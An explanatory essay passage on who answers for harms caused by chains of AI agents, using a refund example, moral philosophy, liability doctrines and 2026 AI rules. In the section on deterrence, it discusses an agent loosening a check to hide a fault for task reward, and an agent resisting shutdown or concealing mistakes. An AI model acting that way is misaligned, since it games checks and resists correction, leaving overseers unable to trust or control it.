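In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that AI produces an abundance of responsible people rather than a shortage. By responsibility he means answerability, the duty to explain one's conduct to those it harmed. People are answerable for a harm if they caused it and already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. His example is a lorry driver who, through sheer bad luck, runs over a child. The driver may be blameless, but he would wrong the parents if he walked away saying that the accident had nothing to do with him.

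Kiener then argues that when a harm has several causes, everyone who contributed is answerable, because one person's responsibility does not shrink as more people contribute. This applies when each cause would have been enough by itself, as when the intake agent omits the price and the policy agent always orders a refund of the full order value. It also applies when the harm requires both causes, as when the intake agent omits the price and the payment agent fails to open the order. Kiener thus rejects the assumption that shares of responsibility must add up to 100%, on which the impossibility theorem for feedback loops depends.

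Kiener's view works well for failures that have no single decisive step, because it does not require one. But the duty to answer is easy to meet, since a short statement that one took care and failed for reasons beyond one's control can be enough. A customer could hear this honestly from the intake team, the policy team, the payment team and the supplier, and still be missing her money. Kiener accepts that the practical difficulty is how to deal with so many answerable people.

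### The moral crumple zone

Responsibility can also fall on one person who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A control-room light led the operators to believe that a relief valve had closed, but the light showed only that the controls had signaled it to close. The valve was stuck open. Accounts of the accident nevertheless stressed operator error. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions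 where automation normally flew the plane.

Diffuse responsibility, which leaves nobody clearly answerable, can occur together with a moral crumple zone, which makes the wrong person answerable. If the retailer's agent pays refunds under the clerk's old login, the teams and the supplier can all blame her.

The two failures need different remedies, and fixing one can cause the other. Naming an owner for refunds keeps responsibility from being spread too thinly. But if the owner cannot see what the agents do, change their limits or stop them, the retailer has only decided in advance whom to blame. The experiments on blame do not show which failure is more common.

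### Why an agent cannot be deterred

People are more careful when they know they may have to answer for a mistake, but Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that AI agents are not. An agent has no career or professional standing to lose, and prison cannot deter it. Engineers can fix the problem after a failure by retraining the agent or shutting it down, but neither is a penalty it had reason to avoid.

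Even an agent that predicts that loosening a check will hide a fault may still loosen it if it is rewarded for finishing its task. DeBardeleben considers giving agents a stake in their own future but thinks this could backfire, because an agent that wanted to keep operating might resist shutdown or conceal its mistakes.

The consequences therefore fall on people and organisations. A common objection is that this is nothing new, since society already holds companies responsible for autopilots and medical devices without expecting the devices to answer. DeBardeleben largely agrees, but argues that liability affects what an agent does only if the company adds controls before the agent acts. The threat of a lawsuit does not stop the payment agent from sending $900, but it may persuade the retailer to install a $200 limit that blocks the payment. He recommends that whatever proposes an action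 never be its only approver and auditor.

DeBardeleben's argument is about how institutions work, and he does not measure how much the fear of consequences improves human work. He also does not weigh the loss of that fear against an advantage of agents, which is that a firm can correct every copy after one failure, while disciplining one clerk may change only that clerk. Still, the argument identifies a real drawback of adding agents. A retailer that replaces ten clerks with ten agents loses ten people who each had a personal reason to be careful, and it has to make up for them with limits, checks and an owner who has something to lose.

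### How the law finds somebody to pay

In the original refund example, the retailer loses $810. A customer generally has no right to keep money paid by mistake, so the retailer can reclaim it without showing which agent was at fault. Cases in which an outsider bears the loss are harder.

Suppose the system takes $900 from the customer's bank account instead of paying her $90, and the missing money leads to $100 in bank charges. The supplier's agent had marked the transaction "authorised", and the retailer's payment agent treated this as permission to charge her. She has lost $1,000, and the retailer still owes her the $90. Three doctrines could help her, although the details vary between countries.

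**Vicarious liability** makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a careless clerk had charged the customer, the customer could claim from the retailer without proving that a manager was at fault. Software is not an employee and cannot commit a legal wrong, so the doctrine applies to an AI agent only by analogy. A court may reach the same result more directly by treating the AI agent's action as the retailer's own. Vicarious liability does not normally cover independent contractors, so the retailer would not usually be vicariously liable for the supplier's wrongs.

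**Strict liability** makes a party pay without proof that it was careless. The customer would only have to show that the retailer's system caused a loss of the kind the rule covers. EU payment law works much like this when a customer did not authorise a payment. Her bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. Strict liability for defective products could in principle apply to a company that sold a faulty agent, but it generally covers injury and property damage, not purely financial loss.

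**Joint and several liability** applies when several parties are liable for the same indivisible harm. The customer can then recover the full $1,000 from either firm. If the court assigns 70% of the fault to the retailer and 30% to the supplier, and the customer collects everything from the retailer, the retailer can claim $300 from the supplier. Many US states have restricted this doctrine. Where each firm owes only its own share, the customer must collect $700 from the retailer and $300 from the supplier.

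Under these doctrines the customer has to connect her loss to a firm, but none of them requires her to know whether the decisive error was the intake note, the word "authorised" or the payment agent's reading of it. That question becomes part of a dispute between the retailer and the supplier, who have the logs and can better afford to argue about it. The law can thus separate accountability from causal attribution, at least where the customer's money is concerned.

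### Rules and rulings in December 2026

In a simple case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held an airline liable for its chatbot's mistake. After a death in the family, a passenger asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, and it wrongly told him that he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket. The airline denied liability for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, without needing to find out why the chatbot had made the mistake.

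California enacted a similar idea in Assembly Bill 316. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or present evidence that another person or company was at fault. The retailer therefore could not use its payment agent's autonomy as a defense, but it could present evidence that the supplier was at fault.

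The EU AI Act places duties on deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if it appears dangerous and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which offers some protection against moral crumple zones. The high-risk list includes hiring and credit scoring, so a system for ordinary shop refunds would probably fall outside it. AIhub reported in August 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, had pushed meaningful enforcement to 2027–2028. The Commission already has powers over general-purpose models, which it may use in response to the test environment disclosures.

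The revised EU Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and the loss of private data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Several manufacturers, including component suppliers, can be jointly and severally liable. The Directive would not help the customer who lost $1,000, because it does not cover purely financial loss. It would not have helped a business like PocketOS either, because only individuals can claim.

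Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) offers guidance on preventing harm but does not assign liability for it. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's summary, it advises organisations to limit risks through design, make people meaningfully accountable, install technical controls and enable users to act responsibly. It also recommends that they divide responsibilities clearly among their own teams and outside suppliers.

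The draft US SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). When only one model was involved, a victim would know whom to sue. If a supplier's agent and a retailer's agent ran on models from different developers, a court would still have to establish whose model caused the harm, or hold both developers liable.

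| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Several agents or suppliers? |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Decided; does not bind other courts | Concerned one chatbot and one company |
| EU AI Act, duties on deployers | Law, with the main high-risk duties delayed | Written for one system at a time, but requires agreements between providers and their suppliers |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Covers several suppliers |
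| California's Assembly Bill 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Covers developers, modifiers and users, and allows shared fault |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary guidance | Addresses both |
| US SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, not law | Aimed at the developer of a model |

Contract law has covered dealings between automated systems for much longer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a US model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, lets two "electronic agents" form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The agent's use of the word "authorised" might therefore bind the supplier. A court would still have to decide whether the word committed the supplier only to accepting a returned kettle or to much more.

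### What liability leaves unsolved

The customer may struggle to prove her claim because she cannot access either firm's logs. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but the EU has withdrawn it, according to AIhub. Once the customer has her money, the retailer and the supplier still need to identify which step caused the loss so they can divide it, and current methods often pick the wrong step.

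A judgment is also worth little against a company with no money. If one of the two firms is insolvent, joint and several liability protects the customer by moving that firm's share of the loss to the other. If the supplier in the example fails, the retailer bears the supplier's $300 as well as its own $700. Agents could make such cases more common, because a firm with three employees can run thousands of agents and cause losses far beyond its assets. Compulsory insurance, as for cars, is one possible answer, although insurers would need better records of how often agents cause harm.

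Contracts can move the loss again. If a vendor limits its liability to a year's fees, a retailer that pays $2,000 a year for an agent and suffers a $200,000 loss may recover only 1% of it. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, argue that firms can safely buy in work from outside agents when the results are cheap to check and responsibility for them can be transferred. When checking is expensive or responsibility stays with the buyer, they expect some organisation to keep the evidence, review and final approval together, even if outside agents do the work. They illustrate the theory with examples such as auditing and legal drafting but do not test it.

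Hydari and Muzaffar also point out that business rules can move from a firm's official systems into instructions for agents, where the rules have no owner, version history or tests. A retailer that uses a prompt to tell an agent when to refuse refunds remains responsible for the refusals, but may later be unable to establish which rule applied on a given day. The customer is not a party to the retailer's contract with its vendor, so a liability cap in that contract does not normally limit her claim. The Product Liability Directive also forbids manufacturers from using contracts to exclude their liability to injured people.

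A firm that settles quickly may also pay the customer without ever telling her what happened, and it may not find out itself. The firm has then met only half of the definition of accountability.

Some harms lead to no legal claim. If a faulty agent underpays refunds to 10,000 customers by $2 each, the retailer keeps $20,000, and no customer has a good reason to sue for $2. The moderator of the German wiki spent six weeks of evenings deleting agents' posts and would find it hard to claim for the lost time. Regulators and group actions can deal with losses too small for individual lawsuits, but only if someone first discovers the losses. That depends on the firm's own records or on a customer who checks a refund closely enough to notice that $2 is missing.
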